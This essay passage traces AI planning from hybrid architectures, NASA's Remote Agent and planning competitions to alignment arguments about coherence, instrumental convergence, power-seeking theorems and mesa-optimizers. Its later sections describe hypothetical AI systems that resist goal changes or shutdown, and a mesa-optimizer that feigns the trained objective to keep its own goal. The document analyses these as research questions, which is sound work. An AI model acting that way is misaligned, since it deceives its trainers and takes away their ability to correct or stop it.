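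The sequencer was the new part, and Bonasso's group used one that James Firby had built from reactive action packages. Each package contains one or more methods for a routine task and a test of whether the task is finished. If one method isn't working, the sequencer can try another without calling the planner.

Suppose that a robot has to go to a camera site and attach something there. The layers exchange messages like these:

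| From | To | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Sequencer | Navigate to the camera site |
| Sequencer | Skills | Turn the thrusters on, go to these coordinates, and report on arrival |
| Skills | Sequencer | The robot has arrived |
| Sequencer | Planner | The navigation task is complete |
| Planner | Sequencer | Attach the item |

The planner's plans do not refer to thrusters, and the skills have no information about why the robot is moving. This partly answers Agre and Chapman's complaint that plans as programs have to be too detailed, because a single step in the plan can stand for a complicated routine, such as undoing several bolts and changing tools two or three times. Unlike the executive they describe, the sequencer also contains a good deal of procedural knowledge. But somebody has to write the packages, so their warning that subplans are hard to write still applies.

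### A spacecraft that received goals

The best-known test of a hybrid architecture took place in May 1999 on Deep Space 1, a NASA probe then more than 96 million kilometres from Earth, according to NASA. Controllers normally operate a spacecraft by sending it long sequences of timed commands, but for this experiment they sent goals to a program called Remote Agent. The program made its own plans by combining those goals with detailed knowledge of the spacecraft's condition and how to operate it (SpaceDaily, *Truckin With Hal In Deep Space*, 1999).

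Remote Agent had three main parts. A planner selected and ordered the spacecraft's activities. An executive carried them out by sending commands to the hardware. A diagnosis program called Livingstone compared the spacecraft's sensor readings with a model of how its components should behave, and inferred what had gone wrong when the two did not match.

JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*, from the NASA laboratory that ran the mission, describes what should happen if the camera stops responding:

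1. The executive consults the diagnosis program, which may suggest a quick remedy, such as turning the camera off and on again.
2. If that doesn't work, the executive requests a new plan that still achieves the mission's goals.
3. If the problem is too serious for that, the software gives up and waits for help from Earth.

Remote Agent used the least demanding response that worked, and it made a new plan only when local repairs had failed. PLANEX had done something similar for Shakey, but Remote Agent could also work out which part had broken.

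Remote Agent took control at 11 a.m. Pacific time on Monday, 17 May. SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999) reports that the software ran the spacecraft successfully for nearly a day and handled a simulated instrument failure. At 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team noticed that it had not shut down the ion engine when it should have. Parts of the software were still running, but the part that issued commands had stopped.

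The cause was a deadlock in the executive, which ran several threads, or parts of a program that run at the same time. A thread would check whether something it needed had happened and, if not, sleep until another thread sent it a signal. On Tuesday morning the signal came in the tiny gap between the check and the sleep, so the thread missed it. The other thread was soon waiting for the sleeping thread, and neither could continue. The programmers had left out a lock that would have closed the gap. The fault had never appeared in tests on the ground because it depended on exact timing. Before the flight, NASA researchers had checked part of the executive with formal methods, which examine a program's possible behaviours mathematically, and found an error of the same type in a different place.

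The deadlock was a programming error, not a planning failure, but hybrid designs are prone to such errors because they have many parts that run at once and wait for each other. The team ran a second, shorter experiment later that week, and JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) reports that the two experiments together met all of the team's objectives.

The success did not lead to wide use. Ron Garret worked on the project and, under his earlier name, Erann Gat, wrote the history of three-layer architectures. In a talk, *The Remote Agent Experiment*, Garret (2012) calls the project a resounding technological success but a political disaster, and says that no interplanetary spacecraft had since been under fully autonomous control.

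Remote Agent is strong evidence that a planner can control a real machine if other software handles execution and repair. It is much weaker evidence that a planner could control a robot in a kitchen, because a spacecraft suits a planner unusually well. Engineers designed every component of the spacecraft and could describe how each one behaves, and nobody else was there to move things around.

### What the hybrids kept

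Hybrid designs kept classical planning's explicit goals, world models and search for action sequences. They dropped the assumptions that a plan should specify everything the machine does and that the world stays the same while the machine plans. They took from Brooks the use of fast connections between sensors and motors that work without waiting for the planner. Their plans were also closer to the partial plans that Suchman and Bratman described, since the lower layers filled in the details according to the situation.

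The hybrid architectures incorporated only part of the critics' position. A sequencer can choose among the methods in its library, but it cannot interpret an instruction as freely as Agre's three walkers interpreted their directions to the subway. People also still had to connect the symbols in the planner's model to the right sensors and objects.

Engineers repaired the planning model without removing goals or search, which is the important point for the optimizer model. The architecture claim is true of Remote Agent's planner, which stored goals and searched for ways to achieve them, though much of the software around it did neither. Engineers included that planner deliberately, so it is not evidence that training would produce one. It does suggest that search is worth the computation in tasks like Kirsh's, where an agent has to prepare for things it cannot yet perceive. The amount of computation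 depends on the planner, and planners were getting much faster.

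## Faster planners and the recovery of classical planning, 1992 to 2011

Around 1990, most general-purpose planners were partial-order planners like NOAH and TWEAK, and they were slow on all but small problems. Over the next decade, researchers found much faster methods that worked from the same kind of input.

The three-box task from 1971 is enough to show how the methods differ. The robot starts at a, boxes 1, 2 and 3 start at b, c and d, and the goal is for all three boxes to be at b. The shortest plan is the four-step one that STRIPS found, in which the robot fetches box 2 and then box 3.

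### Planning as a logic puzzle

Henry Kautz and Bart Selman proposed handing the search to a program that was not designed for planning at all. A satisfiability solver takes a logical formula and looks for a way to make each of its variables true or false so that the whole formula comes out true. To use one, a planner fixes the number of steps and creates a variable for every fact and every action at each step, such as "box 2 is at b after step 3". The formula then imposes these conditions:

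- The initial facts hold at the start, and the goal holds at the end.
- If an action occurs, its preconditions hold before it and its effects hold after it.
- A fact stays as it was unless some action changes it.
- Actions that interfere with each other do not occur in the same step.

For the three boxes, the formulas for one, two and three steps have no solution. The formula for four steps has a solution, and the action variables that are true in that solution make up the plan. A planner that adds steps one at a time therefore also proves that no plan with fewer steps exists. Kautz's list of papers on the method, *STRIPS Planning as Boolean Satisfiability Testing*, runs from 1992 to 2006.

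### Graphplan

Avrim Blum and Merrick Furst's Graphplan, from 1995, first works out, with little computation, what could be true after each step. After one step, the robot could be at a, b, c or d. After two, box 2 could be at b, and so could box 3, so every part of the goal is already possible on its own.

Graphplan also records which pairs of facts cannot be true at the same time. Pushing box 2 requires the robot to be at c and pushing box 3 requires it to be at d, and it cannot be at both after one step. The two parts of the goal stay incompatible until the fourth step. Graphplan starts searching for a plan only at that step, working backwards from the goal and using only actions that its graph has shown to be possible. In a 2007 survey of the field, Nau writes that this restriction made Graphplan much faster than partial-order planners.

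Kautz and Selman then combined the two ideas in a planner called BlackBox, which builds Graphplan's graph and turns it into a formula. In the late 1990s, BlackBox needed six minutes to find a 105-step delivery plan in a world with about 10¹⁶ possible states. STRIPS had taken one or two minutes to find plans of four to six steps.

### Ignoring what actions undo

The simplest way to plan is to start from the initial state, try the available actions, and continue from whichever resulting state looks closest to the goal. This requires an estimate of the remaining distance, called a heuristic. According to Nau, state-space search got little attention for years because nobody knew how to produce a good heuristic for an arbitrary problem.

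The solution was to solve an easier problem in which actions have no delete lists. Whatever becomes true stays true, so a robot that goes from a to c counts as being in both places. This simplification is the delete relaxation, and the number of steps in a plan for the easier problem serves as the estimate. Suppose the robot has just gone to c. Its options compare as follows:

| Next move | Steps still needed if nothing is undone | Steps really needed |
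|---|---|---|
| Push box 2 to b | 2 | 2 |
| Push box 2 to d | 2 | 3 |
| Push box 2 to a | 3 | 3 |
| Go to d | 3 | 3 |
| Go to a or b | 4 | 4 |

The estimate rules out most of the bad moves, but it does not distinguish between the first two. If boxes 2 and 3 are both at d, the robot has to push one to b and come back for the other. In the relaxed problem, the robot still counts as being at d after it moves to b, so the estimate leaves out the walk back.

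Blai Bonet and Héctor Geffner's planner HSP used an estimate of this kind in 1998. Hoffmann and Nebel (2001), in *The FF Planning System*, describe a faster successor called FF, short for Fast-Forward. Bylander had proved that finding the shortest relaxed plan is NP-hard, so FF quickly finds a reasonably short one instead. It searches outwards from the current state until it reaches a state with a lower estimate, moves there, and repeats. It considers only "helpful" actions, those that could start the relaxed plan. At the beginning of the three-box task these are going to c and going to d, so FF does not consider going to b. If this quick search fails, FF switches to a more thorough one.

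A state with no relaxed plan has no real plan either, so FF can safely discard it. But a state can have a relaxed plan and no real one. Hoffmann (2003), in *The Metric-FF Planning System*, extended the method to quantities such as fuel, but a truck in the relaxed problem never uses up fuel.

*The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2006) describes a planner that became the basis for many later ones. It replaces separate true-or-false facts with variables such as the robot's position, and the relaxation lets one variable have several values at once. LAMA, which won its track of the 2008 competition, added a count of landmarks, which are facts that every plan must make true at some point. In the three-box task, one landmark is the robot being at c. LAMA finds a first plan quickly and spends the remaining time looking for better ones.

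### What the competitions showed

Since 1998 researchers have compared planners at the International Planning Competition, using problems that the organisers write in a shared language called PDDL. Torralba and Croitoru (2018) report in *Planning Systems and the IPC*, an openly personal history of the series, that the five planners of 1998 performed about equally well. In 2000, planners using the delete relaxation, especially FF, solved problems that had been out of reach. Computers had become far faster since STRIPS, but a jump within two years must have come mainly from the method. Hoffmann (2005), in *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works*, likewise credits the technique with letting general planners solve far larger problems than before.

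These results suggest that Chapman was too pessimistic about practical planning problems, at least the kinds people choose for competitions. The worst case is as hard as ever, and organisers have found problems for which the relaxation is a poor guide. In Floortile, from 2011, robots paint a floor and cannot cross painted tiles. A robot can trap itself, but in the relaxed problem a painted tile also remains unpainted, so the robot can always get out. LAMA nevertheless won its track again that year.

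The scores need to be read with care. SGPlan won in 2004 and 2006, but when competitors had to publish their source code in 2008, Malte Helmert found that it identified particular competition domains, partly by their names, and switched to methods written specially for them. Progress was also uneven. In 2008 the organisers used plain FF, which ignored action costs, as a baseline. LAMA scored 236 points to the baseline's 176, and no other entrant in that track beat the baseline.

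### A planner that expected no surprises

The 2004 competition added a track in which actions had several possible outcomes with known probabilities. Most entrants reasoned about those probabilities. The winner, FF-Replan, ignored them. Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, explain how it worked:

1. Give every action a single certain effect, namely its most likely outcome.
2. Have FF find a plan for this simplified problem.
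3. Follow the plan until something unexpected happens.
4. Make a new plan from the new state, and continue.

This is very close to the arrangement that Agre and Chapman had compared to driving until the car hits something. According to Torralba and Croitoru, the team members told the conference that they had written the program as a sanity check and that it had then beaten them.

Younes, Littman and colleagues (2005), in *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition*, attribute FF-Replan's win largely to their own choice of problems. Fourteen of the 20 were noisy versions of classical tasks. Nine involved stacking blocks, and a block slipped onto the table a quarter of the time. The other five involved delivering boxes by truck and plane, and a truck went to the wrong city a fifth of the time. Both kinds of accident only added a few steps. FF-Replan reached the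 goal in all 30 runs on 12 of these 14 problems, while the runner-up did so on five.

Yoon and colleagues later tried a second version, which turns each possible outcome into a separate action. If a move might succeed or fail, FF can choose the action in which it succeeds. This version succeeded in every run on all 14 problems. With 21 blocks, it took an average of three seconds per run, including replanning. The simple method of unstacking everything and rebuilding can take 84 steps on this task, even when every move succeeds.

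### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Younes and colleagues had also designed problems to defeat a planner of this kind. In Tireworld, a car gets a flat tire on 15% of its moves and is stranded if it has no spare. The direct route has nine moves and no spares, so the chance of arriving is 0.85⁹, or 23%. A longer route passes several spares, and a car that collects them arrives 57% of the time. In FF-Replan's model the tire never goes flat, so its plans do not need a spare. Replanning after a flat does not help, because a car without a spare can no longer reach its destination.

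In Exploding Blocksworld, each block has a 30% chance of exploding the first time it is put down, which destroys whatever is underneath. The usual method of moving every block to the table has a 92% chance of destroying the table after seven blocks. A careful planner first sets blocks off on top of others it does not need. In Towers of Hanoise, a dropped disk is lost for good, and the safest way to move the disks changes partway through.

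| Problem | Best possible success rate | FF-Replan assuming the likeliest outcome | FF-Replan choosing its outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tireworld | 57% | 7 of 30 runs | 7 of 30 runs |
| Exploding Blocksworld | 49% | 3 of 30 runs | 5 of 30 runs |
| Towers of Hanoise | 62% | 0 of 30 runs | 11 of 30 runs |

Seven runs in 30 is 23%, which matches the success rate calculated for the direct route. But planners that reasoned about probabilities were not reliably better. In Exploding Blocksworld, none of the other entrants in 2004 reached the goal.

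The organisers chose the 2008 problems so that weighing risks would matter, and FF-Replan fell far behind. The official results of the International Planning Competition (2008) list RFF as the track's winner. Like FF-Replan, RFF calls FF on a simplified problem, but it combines the resulting plans into a policy. When RFF reaches a state that the policy does not cover, it plans a way back to a covered state.

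FF-Replan therefore failed less because it replanned than because of what it assumed when it planned. A planner that assumes every move causes a flat will travel from spare to spare wherever they are close enough together. *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning* (2017) describes a program that learns from a practice problem which outcomes to assume. The paper shows that, with a good choice of outcomes, simple replanning can be optimal even on some problems meant to defeat it.

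This means Agre and Chapman's complaint about replanning applies to fewer cases. Responding to surprises after they happen works well where accidents are easy to repair, as Agre expected them to be in everyday life, but it fails where one accident can end the task. In those cases an agent has to consider in advance what might go wrong.

### Solving a model and obtaining one

The competition organisers gave all these planners every object, every operator and the goal. The operators' listed effects were correct by definition, because the same file defined the simulated world. In the 2004 probabilistic track, a server also reported the exact state after every action, so no planner had to recognise a block or discover that a tire was flat. The recovery was in search using a supplied formal model, and the competitions did not test whether a machine could get the model or the goal from the world.

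Torralba and Croitoru describe the credo of automatic planning as "Physics, not advice", meaning that people should describe the problem and leave the planner to work out how to solve it. In 1998 the organisers disguised the names in one delivery problem so that developers would not understand it. The disguise did not affect the search, which depends only on how the symbols are related, not on what they refer to. This is very convenient for a general planner, but it also means faster search does not answer Agre and Chapman's objection that something has to connect the symbols to the right objects.

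Human knowledge could still help with the search as well. Some planners accept advice about a particular domain, such as rules for discarding unpromising actions. *The 3rd International Planning Competition* (Long and Fox, 2003) reports that one of these, TLPlan, solved all 894 problems it attempted in 2002, while FF solved 237 of 284 in the main competition. The two planners attempted different sets of problems, and it is hard to tell how much of TLPlan's success was due to the people who wrote its advice. Subbarao Kambhampati joked that anyone downloading SHOP2, another planner of this type, would also need to download Dana Nau, whose group built it.

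A program can also learn its model from experience, but a planner may then exploit the model's oddities. In *Planning with Noisy Probabilistic Relational Rules*, Lang and Toussaint (2010) gave FF-Replan learned rules about handling objects. FF-Replan often built plans around unlikely outcomes, such as getting a ball onto the table by a tricky method that usually fails. Planning for only the most likely outcome did not fix this, because several outcomes were often about equally likely. The search was working properly in these cases, but its plans were good only in the simplified model. Marklund and colleagues' idealized agent cannot make this kind of mistake because it knows the true environment.

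The difficulty of obtaining models also shows in the planners that were used in practice. In his 2007 survey, Nau lists planning software that worked on the Mars rovers, on Amada's sheet-metal bending machines, and in Bridge Baron, which won the 1997 world championship of computer bridge. But each of these planners was built for a single domain, as were most planners in practical use. Nau says that Mars exploration and metal bending satisfy none of the assumptions of classical planning.

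General planners are now used as components in systems where other software supplies the model and handles the model's errors. *POrTAL* (2025), a planner for robots that search for objects, still simplifies a problem and calls a classical planner, as FF-Replan did, but it is meant to avoid a known weakness of FF-Replan. A robot looking for a cup that is probably on the desk should glance at the kitchen table on its way past. FF-Replan sends the robot straight to the desk without checking the table, so the robot has to come back if the cup is not on the desk.

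## Alignment research adopts the optimizer model, 2000 to 2019

Competition planners received their goals from a file, and nobody had reason to fear what else they might do to achieve them. In the 2000s a few researchers began to ask what else machines far more capable than people might do to achieve their goals. They took their model of such a machine from decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, rather than from planning research.

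Steve Omohundro was one of the first to adopt the optimizer model. He argued in a 2007 paper that an agent either maximizes expected utility or has "vulnerabilities" that make it waste resources. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) rejects this argument and traces its use in AI safety to Omohundro's paper.

### Expected utility

A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, and an agent that maximizes expected utility picks the option with the highest average, weighting each outcome by its probability. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017), an essay that defends the argument, gives an example. Suppose someone values an apple at 1, an orange at 2 and a plum at 0.5. They can trade one apple for a coin flip that pays an orange on heads and three plums on tails. The flip is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.75 to them, so they should make the trade.

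In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit some utility function in this way exactly if they meet four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble with X as a prize to the same gamble with Y in X's place.
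- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

The theorem gives no reason to expect that an agent will meet these conditions. Money-pump arguments try to provide one.

### Three contracts and a dean

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a job candidate in 1955 with a choice of three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in prestige costs only a little money. But they prefer C to A, because C pays much more. They currently hold A and can bribe the dean to switch contracts.

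| The candidate holds | The dean offers | Why the candidate accepts | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | Much better pay | $20 |
| C | B | More prestige for slightly less pay | $40 |
| B | A | More prestige for slightly less pay | $60 |

The candidate is back where they started, $60 poorer, and the dean can begin again.

A candidate who knew all three offers in advance could escape. They would foresee that taking B leads to paying for A, which they like less than C, so they would stop at C. Gustafsson therefore changes the offers. The dean now announces that the candidate can pay $20 to keep A, which ends the matter. If they refuse, they can have B, which also ends it. If they refuse that too, they choose between C and A, with nothing to pay. The candidate reasons backwards:

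1. At the last choice, they would take C, because they prefer it to A.
2. Refusing B therefore means getting C, so they would take B.
3. Refusing to pay therefore means getting B. They prefer A to B even at a cost of $20, so they pay.

They have paid for something they could have kept for free by refusing the first two offers and then choosing A. Foresight does not prevent this, because their preferences cause the loss.

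A strategy is dominated if another available strategy does better by the agent's own standards in some respect and worse in none, as keeping A for nothing does here. Applying this reasoning to AI, Yudkowsky argues that a very capable system may still waste resources in ways too subtle to be worth fixing, but that people would be unlikely to notice waste the system had missed. To them, it would look like an agent with consistent utilities.

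In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a hospital administrator called Robert wants only to save as many lives as possible. If he pays $1 million for a transplant that saves one child and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, he could save more lives for less money. If he makes every such improvement, his choices will fit a consistent price for a life, apart from complications with options too large for his budget. For example, he might accept everything under $500,000 a life and reject everything over $600,000. An observer could then predict his choices by assuming a price of $510,000 or $590,000. Robert would look as if he were using a price, although he may never have thought of one.

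So if the coherence argument works, it establishes the behaviour claim. It assumes the pressure claim, because something has to remove wasteful agents or make them change, but it doesn't assume the architecture claim.

### A robot that only twitches

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, accepts that a superintelligent system would look like an expected utility maximizer, but argues that we can infer nothing from this about what it would do. One example is a robot that constantly twitches. Let h be everything that has happened so far, and let U(h, a) be 1 if a is the action the robot takes after h, and 0 otherwise. The robot gets the highest possible utility at every moment, so it maximizes U. The same construction works for any agent, including one that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A".

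It works because U scores whole histories, which the theorem allows. If utility depended only on the final state of the world, paying to end up back where you started would always be a waste. But people often care about histories too. A tourist who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home is not being money-pumped, because she values the trip.

Shah adds that a slightly wrong utility function of this kind need not be dangerous. If it wrongly assigns a 1 to a history in which Shah stubs a toe, the result may be a stubbed toe. Catastrophe requires an error about something broader, such as whether people care that their experiences are real. Functions that can contain such errors are a small, special group.

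This objection is correct but limited, as Shah acknowledges. Shah expects a system with an explicitly represented utility function to usually behave in a goal-directed way, because the function would have to be fairly simple. If so, the claim about architecture would support the claim about behaviour. Shah also agrees that nobody would build the twitching robot, but points out that this is a fact about builders and does not follow from the mathematics.

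One useful reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (Fernandez, 2019), proposes that behaviour is goal-directed when a utility function that predicts it is shorter than a plain description of it. The twitching robot fails this test because its utility function would have to list every twitch. The proposal does not settle whether capable systems would pass.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that Shah addresses what is logically possible, when the important question is what is likely. An observer may be able to find a utility function that fits any behaviour, but the system itself may have conflicting preferences. Grace imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym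 only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than they had at $5. The program might have wanted exactly that sequence, but if it wants its user to have both a good membership and money, and weighs them differently each time, it has a reason to change.

If the program doesn't change itself, its makers have a similar reason to change it, and a more consistent competitor may replace it. Grace thinks the program would most likely become a less wasteful version of itself. For example, it might settle on a fixed price for morning classes, but it would be very unlikely to start valuing twitching. Wasting less would make it more effective at bringing about whatever outcomes it prefers, so coherence would tend to make it more goal-directed.

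This is the pressure claim, and Grace says the strength of the pressure is unknown. Humans have been under it for hundreds of thousands of years and still choose inconsistently between gambles. Grace also accepts that the argument may not apply directly to a system that has nothing like preferences. Whether a given AI system has anything like preferences can't be determined from theorems about rational choice.

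### An egg and a wedding album

Thornley disputes an earlier step. Alignment researchers have often written that "coherence theorems" prove that an agent must either maximize expected utility or risk following dominated strategies. Thornley went through the theorems they cite and found none that proves this. Dominated strategies are not part of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. They are part of the complete class theorem, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

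Completeness is the weak point. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, they would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. But they might still have no preference, in which case they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps has incomplete preferences, so no utility function represents them.

In a money pump for gaps, an agent holding the egg and a dollar swaps them for the album, since it doesn't prefer either. Then it swaps the album for the egg alone, for the same reason, and has lost a dollar. But unlike the candidate with the three contracts, it never had to make the losing trade. It can follow the rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down, so after giving up the egg and the dollar, it keeps the album. Thornley shows that an agent can always follow this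 rule without acting against any preference if it knows which trades are coming, reasons backwards and has transitive strict preferences.

Thornley's rule makes an earlier choice constrain a later one, much as plans do for Bratman's agents. Gustafsson excludes this by assuming that only the options still open should affect a choice, and also argues that sticking to a plan is not a rational way out of a money pump. But alignment researchers need to know what machines will do, and a machine could follow Thornley's rule even if doing so is irrational.

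Shah objected to Thornley's title on the grounds that every theorem has assumptions, and he proved a small theorem showing that an agent that can't be money-pumped can't have cyclic preferences. Thornley replied that ruling out cycles falls well short of establishing a utility function. By the end of the exchange, they agreed that completeness is an extra assumption and disagreed mainly about whether other writers had made a serious mistake in leaving it out. The money pump is therefore a good argument against cyclic preferences but a much weaker one for the full optimizer model.

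### What almost any goal requires

Another line of argument assumes a goal and derives its consequences. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) defines an artificial intelligence as a system that has goals and tries to achieve them by acting in the world. It argues that such a system will turn its goals into a utility function and then protect that function from change. For example, a system whose goal is to prove theorems would resist being changed to play chess instead, because it would judge the change by its present goal and expect to prove fewer theorems.

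In a 2012 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis. Aims such as staying in operation and acquiring resources would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so intelligent agents with very different goals are likely to pursue them. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, had imagined a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, that might turn the planet and everyone on it into computing equipment.

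This argument depends on a strong form of the behaviour claim. We must be able to use the assumption that the system has a goal to predict what it will do in situations nobody has observed, including an attempt to switch it off. More time or resources must also help achieve the goal, which may not be true of a small job the system can finish in a minute. The argument doesn't strictly depend on the architecture claim, but it does require the system to find useful means that nobody taught it, which is easier to imagine in a system that searches for them.

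Critics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker suspected that the idea that AI would seek power came from imagining machines as people. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle this by proving a result about power-seeking in agents with no human traits.

### A theorem about keeping options open

A graph simpler than theirs is enough to show how the proof works. From the start, an agent can go left or right. Left leads to a state in which it is off for good. Right leads to a junction, and from there it can enter room 1 or room 2 and stay for ever. The agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, so only the place where it ends up matters. Suppose the rewards for the three places are 1, 2 and 3 in some order:

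| Off | Room 1 | Room 2 | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |

Going right is best in four of the six cases, whatever the specific reward values. Swapping the rewards for "off" and room 1 turns each reward function that favours left into a different one that favours right. The arrangements in which room 2 is best also favour right, so right is best more often than left. With a thousand rooms instead of two, being off would be best in only about one arrangement in a thousand. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Pac-Man, where a player who avoids the ghosts can still reach thousands of outcomes. For most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score, the best policy avoids dying immediately.

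They also define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s, it is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V\*(s, γ) is the most reward an agent starting there can expect to collect. The weight given to later rewards is set by γ, which is between 0 and 1. The average is over many possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't affect, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of ½, the average of one such number. The junction has a power of ⅔, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

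The result depends on several assumptions:

- The agent follows an optimal policy in a finite environment whose state it can always observe. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, extends part of the theory to policies that are slightly less than optimal.
- Rewards belong to states. A function like Shah's, which rewards each twitch in its place in history, is outside the theorem.
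- The agent cares about the distant future. If it cares only about the next reward, then "off" and the junction are equally likely to be better.
- "Most" reward functions means most ways of rearranging a function's rewards, with each rearrangement counted once. Designers don't pick rewards at random.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge the last difficulty, but think it may be hard to write a reward function that produces the behavior its designers want without encouraging harmful power-seeking. They also say they don't yet understand when seeking power in their sense takes power away from others. Keeping options open can be harmless or even welcome. For example, the same reasoning implies that a robot crossing a room should tend not to smash a vase, since it cannot put the vase back together.

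The theorem counters the charge of anthropomorphism, because the tendency comes from the shape of the graph and requires no survival instinct. But it applies to a real system only if the behaviour claim holds, meaning that the system acts nearly as well as possible for some reward function over states. Expecting this of systems that nobody has built yet also requires the pressure claim. The proof does not depend on how the policy is computed, so it does not need the architecture claim.

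### An optimizer found by an optimizer

A system rewarded for one thing in training may come to pursue another. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the standard terms for this possibility. Training is itself an optimizer, because it searches through the possible settings of a neural network's parameters for ones that score well on a base objective, which the programmers chose. Some of those settings may make the network run a search of its own, for example by predicting the results of several plans and picking the best. Such a network is a mesa-optimizer (from the Greek for "below"), and the standard it uses to pick is its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever standard happened to produce good scores during training, not one that anyone wrote.

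Suppose a network is trained to solve mazes and rewarded for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. The objectives "reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward. In a new maze with a blue door and some red objects, a network that had learned to reach doors would go to the door, while one that had learned to reach red things would go to a red object. The danger is that the second network would still be good at mazes, so it could work out a route to the wrong object. Herbert the robot could grasp the wrong object but could not work out a route to it.

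Hubinger and colleagues divide the alignment problem into outer alignment, which means choosing a base objective that matches what people want, and inner alignment, which means getting the mesa-objective to match the base objective. They worry most about a mesa-optimizer that has learned what the base objective is and pursues it only as a means to some other end. For example, a network whose goal was to reach red objects might go to blue doors throughout training so that training would not change that goal. This applies Omohundro's argument about protecting goals to a system that is still learning.

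The mesa-optimizer is the clearest form of the architecture claim. Like STRIPS, it has an explicitly represented objective and searches through candidates, but it acquires both through training. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which is what an observer would infer from perfect knowledge of the system's behaviour. They expect the two to agree in a system that searches, but concede in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for coherent objectives. If so, a network could be dangerous without being a mesa-optimizer, and finding a search inside a network would not prove that it pursues one goal in every situation.

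The argument also depends on the pressure claim, since mesa-optimizers are a practical problem only if training tends to produce them. The 2019 paper gives reasons why it might, and examples of networks that engineers had deliberately designed to plan. It does not report a mesa-optimizer that arose by accident.

### Carlsmith's agentic planning

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) tries to make the case for concern without relying on utility maximization. The argument is about systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or military strategy. They have "strategic awareness", meaning their world models represent fairly accurately what they could gain by acquiring and keeping power over people. And they do agentic planning, meaning they use world models to make plans that serve their objectives, and then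 carry out those plans.

Carlsmith then argues that people will have strong incentives to build such systems, and that versions that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than versions that do but still look attractive to use. Some of these systems could then seek power on a large scale and permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith compares them with nuclear contamination, which is also hard to contain but isn't trying to spread. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance that humanity is disempowered in this way by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later at over 10%.

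The definition of agentic planning closely resembles the account of action that Agre and Chapman had attacked. It is less strict in some ways, since the world model need only be reasonably accurate and the system need not follow a plan exactly. Read literally, it is still an architecture claim, because the system must contain plans and a model. But the argument does not require either, because a system that only behaved as if it had planned to avoid shutdown would be just as hard to stop. On this weaker reading, Carlsmith needs the behaviour claim and a version of the pressure claim in which much of the pressure comes from people who want systems that can get things done.

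## Which objections to planning reach the optimizer model, 2018 to 2026

Agre and Chapman objected to treating plans as programs because planning is intractable, the world is unpredictable, plans need too much detail, and nothing connects a plan's symbols to the right things. These objections don't apply to their own program, Pengi, which does no search, chooses afresh at every tick of the game clock, has no list of steps, and picks out a bee by its current role. Yet Agre and Chapman considered Pengi's activity goal-directed, so the four objections are not objections to having goals.

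Still, Pengi lacks the ability that makes the optimizer model alarming, which is finding new means to a goal. Suppose a programmer added a lever to the game that froze every bee permanently. Pengi would ignore it, because none of its gates respond to levers. An agent that searched for ways to win, with a world model that included the lever, would pull it. Omohundro's argument that a system with almost any goal will protect itself and gather resources depends on this ability. So an objection to planning could weaken the case for worry without disputing that machines have goals, if it showed that they are unlikely to find new means to them.

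### Intractability

A perfect optimizer would face a harder problem than a classical planner. Suppose there are two possible actions at each step and two possible observations after each action. A classical planner chooses among 1,024 fixed sequences of ten actions. The optimizer needs a policy, which gives an action for every series of observations it might have made. There are 1,023 such series before the tenth action, so the number of possible policies has 308 digits. Some methods find the best policy without comparing them all, but in general the number of situations they have to consider still doubles with each step.

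In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, Grace concludes that every goal-directed thing, including people, is at best a "pseudo-agent", because nothing physical can maximize utility. The range has a thermostat near one end and, near the other, a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire.

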